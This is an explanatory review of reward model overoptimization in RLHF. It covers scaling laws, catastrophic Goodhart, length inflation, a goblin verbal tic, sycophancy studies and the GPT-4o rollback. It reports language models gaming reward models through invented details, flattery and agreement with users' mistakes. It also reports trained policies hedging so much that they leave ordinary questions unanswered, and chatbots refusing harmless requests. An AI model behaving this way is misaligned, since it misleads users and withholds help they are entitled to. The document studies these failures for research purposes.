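Overoptimization means that the reward model's score keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, levels off or falls. Measuring it directly would take a very large number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model's scores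 and used the gold model to measure the quality of the policy's answers.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, quality first rose and then fell while the small model's score kept climbing. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the quality curves:

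$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\quad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The values of *a* and *b* depend on the method, the size of the small reward model and the amount of training data. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, best-of-*n* quality peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and falls back to its starting level at *d* = 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 24 million.

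Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not overoptimize more. With or without the KL penalty, quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. The gold model also never makes the mistakes people make, so the experiment captures only the errors from fitting a smaller model to limited data.

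According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO also gets worse when it moves the policy far from its starting point, even though it has no separate reward model. In methods that use a reward model, retraining it on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated the test with newer open models of one to two billion parameters. Two reward models with eight billion parameters each supplied the measure of real quality, and training used RLOO with a β of 0.005. They calculated how much of the score gain was not real:

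$$\text{share not real} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in real quality}}{\text{gain in score}}$$

If the score rises by 2 and real quality by 1.2, the share of the score gain not matched by real quality is 40%. After 600 training steps, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the combination of policy and reward model. Quality levelled off instead of falling, which the team attributes to the KL penalty. When the team chose the best of 64 answers, training the reward models on more rated pairs cut the share from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 17% with 80,000.

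### Rare answers with extreme scores

The KL penalty can also fail completely if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, the probability of a score above *t* falls at least exponentially as *t* grows, while in a heavy-tailed one it falls more slowly.

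Suppose training raises the probability of answers that score at least *t* to 10/*t*. This adds at least about 10 points to the average score. The table shows the KL divergence this requires.

| Score *t* | New probability | KL if the starting probability is 1/*t*² (heavy tail) | KL if it is *e*⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

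When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can gain 10 points on average for almost no penalty by giving an extremely overrated answer once in 100,000 attempts. Its other answers stay the same, so real quality does not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They proved that weakening the penalty can raise quality without limit when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, but they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality.

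The reward models tested appeared to be light-tailed, which is the safe case. Starling, a seven-billion-parameter reward model, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. In a search for token sequences with extreme scores, the best one scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's usual answers, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and gain only 0.02 points. The problem cannot occur when scores have an upper limit, as with an automatic check that gives 0 or 1.

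### Invented details and unanswered questions

A habit can spread without an extreme score if the starting model already shows it. Wang, Du and colleagues showed this with two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, that were equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Neither could check facts. The Qwen reward model scored confident details above honest uncertainty, while the Llama one gave high scores to signs of diligence, such as advice on where to look.

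The team then asked the trained policies ordinary factual questions and questions about roughly 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

| Policy and reward model | Invents details about things that don't exist (%) | Leaves ordinary questions unanswered (%) | Answers ordinary questions correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen after SFT | 83 | 10 | 41 |
| Qwen, Qwen reward model | 97 | 10 | 35 |
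| Qwen, Llama reward model | 17 | 67 | 21 |
| Llama after SFT | 95 | 21 | 35 |
| Llama, Qwen reward model | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama, Llama reward model | 30 | 98 | 2 |

Training with the Llama reward model produced an extreme form of hedging, in which the policies usually explained how to look up an answer instead of giving it. This is reasonable when a user asks about a study that does not exist, but useless when they ask for the capital of Australia. Training made the habit common in both cases because the reward model did not distinguish between them.

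*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a related error in which a reward model learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

Chatbots also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with two competing rewards, one for exploring harmful lines of thought in its reasoning and one for giving a safe final answer. The resulting model refused ambiguous prompts less often without becoming less safe, and had the lowest rate of needless refusals among a wide range of models.

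### Length

Longer answers win more often in human comparisons, so reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that researchers have found this link since RLHF was first used on language models.

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO with a reward model raised the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that rescales the rewards within each group of answers kept the average at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra length was not needed for the improvement.

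Other corrections have had side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that weakened the link between score and length, one by balancing the training data and the other by modelling length separately. Both made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer. The paper argues that reward models rely on several misleading signs of quality, so suppressing one pushes training towards the others. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the rank correlation between score and length was still between 0.31 and 0.50 after a correction to the scores. In one case it rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

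Wang, Du and colleagues compared several corrections using the same Qwen policy and reward model. AI judges compared the trained policies' answers with the SFT model's.

| Change to the scores | Answers preferred to the SFT model's (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6 |
| Points off for length | 60.4 |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 61.4 |
| Check 2% of answers, with large fines | 67.2 |
| Check 20% of answers, with small fines | 71.4 |

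The length penalty cut the average answer to 152 tokens and worsened it. Combining reward models in a simple way, by using the lower of two scores, lengthened the answers to 728 tokens. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had reported benefits from combining reward models, so the result may depend on which models developers combine and how.

In the last two rows, the team replaced the reward model's score for some randomly chosen answers with the measure of real quality, and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had greatly overrated the answer. The average penalty was the same in both rows. Frequent small penalties worked better, probably because rare large ones made the training signal very noisy. In practice, developers would need a more reliable judge for these checks. Even in the better run, four out of five answers went unchecked.

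Formatting spreads as well. In three series of public models, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, the team found that the share of answers with structured formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points between SFT and DPO, then stayed flat through reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

### Overused words and the goblin case

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) examined why ChatGPT overuses certain words and considered RLHF a plausible cause. Its experiments were inconclusive, but they suggested that people may react differently to "delve" than to other overused words.

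In a later case, OpenAI could examine its own training. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

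The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so they mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other answers.

The instructions explained only part of this, so OpenAI looked at the rewards. It used its programming tool Codex to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style gave the creature answers higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. The percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, but even a small difference can spread a habit. If 1% of the starting model's answers contain a creature and those answers score 0.05 higher, the odds rule with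 a β of 0.01 raises the share to about 60%.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as training went on, creature words also became more common without the instructions, by nearly the same proportion. The model uses the same weights for every style, so a change learned in one can carry over to the others.

Developers also reuse a model's answers as training examples, which can create a loop. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, and goblins become more common in the model's output. Some of that output then becomes SFT data, which teaches the next model the same habit. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. These examples make the loop likely but do not show how much it contributed to the habit.

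OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. The company also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and makes an exception for relevant cases, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. An instruction like this suppresses the habit only where it is present, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

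### Do raters reward agreement?

Sycophancy is harder to remove than a verbal tic because some people like it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons for 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. No single feature changed the chance that raters would choose an answer by more than about 6%, but agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

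In a test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that supported the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The persuasive answer beat a correction with an explanation 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, and less often on the others. The researchers had picked each misleading answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so these percentages show what a policy might find under strong optimisation. Ordinary sycophantic answers would win less often.

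Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes agreement more common. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let *m*₁ be the average of *e* raised to *r*/β over the starting model's agreeing answers, and *m*₀ the same average over its correcting answers. Under the ideal policy,

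$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{starting odds} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

These averages weight the highest scores heavily. Suppose the starting model agrees 10% of the time and all its correcting answers score 1. Of its agreeing answers, nine in ten score 0 and one in ten scores 3, so their simple average is only 0.3.

| β | *m*₁ ÷ *m*₀ | Share of answers that agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 8 |
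| 1 | 1.07 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 38 |
| 0.25 | 298 | 97 |

Mild training makes agreement with a user's mistake rarer, but strong training makes it the most common response, even though the reward model scores corrections higher on average. A developer who checked only average scores would miss the problem.

Shapira and colleagues took many prompts that contained a false belief and, for each one, had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-*n* sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest.

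Their proposed correction subtracts a fixed penalty, β log(*m*₁/*m*₀), from every agreeing answer on such a prompt. At β = 0.5 in the example, the penalty is 0.86, which returns the share of agreeing answers to 10%. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, but agreement can be implicit, and a policy might learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The team did not test the correction in full training.

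In an experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues, training did not increase sycophancy. The reward models gave about the same scores to answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion as to answers that did not, and the trained policies followed such suggestions about as often as before. A habit can persist through training when it has little effect on the reward model's scores, while a habit that raises those scores becomes more common.

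### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update with the thumbs-based reward on April 24 and 25, 2025. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

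OpenAI blamed the thumbs ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights on two reward signals can make training favor flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the flattering answer 3 points above the frank one. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the frank answer leads by 0.6 points. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

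A thumbs rating comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this makes ratings favor sycophantic answers more, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer an answer that shares it.

OpenAI missed the problem before release partly because its checks relied on similar evidence. It gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

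OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first account of the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with personality or honesty block a release even when user tests look good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

### The newest measurements

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) also examined what raters reward, and separated justified agreement from unjustified. The researchers used an AI grader on three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's, votes from users of the Chatbot Arena website, and Community Alignment, which covers raters in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

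| Percentage points | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Wrong moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In most comparisons in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, both answers agreed with the user equally, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. This gives less reason to blame raters than the 2023 results did, but the Chatbot Arena figure for wrong moral claims is large. Visitors to that site vote on answers to their own prompts, which fits the suspicion about thumbs ratings. A reward model could also learn from the many correct claims that agreement is good in general, and then reward agreement with wrong ones.

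AI judges can introduce the same error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter Llama model for 1,000 steps on rubrics for 20 values, and on opposite rubrics for the same values. Models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The effect was small, and the team had chosen values likely to produce it. Rubrics for randomly chosen values sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

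They also tested 14 finished models, which agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time. The models may have differed in every stage of training, so the range is weak evidence about the effect of ratings, but it shows that a very low rate is possible. Adding a short profile of the user just before the question raised the rate for all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points.

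Low rates on such tests may not hold for personal advice. A 2026 study in *Science* compared 11 AI systems with people. According to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, the systems affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that they sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A single conversation with a sycophantic system made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair a relationship. Participants still preferred these systems, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would reinforce the habit.
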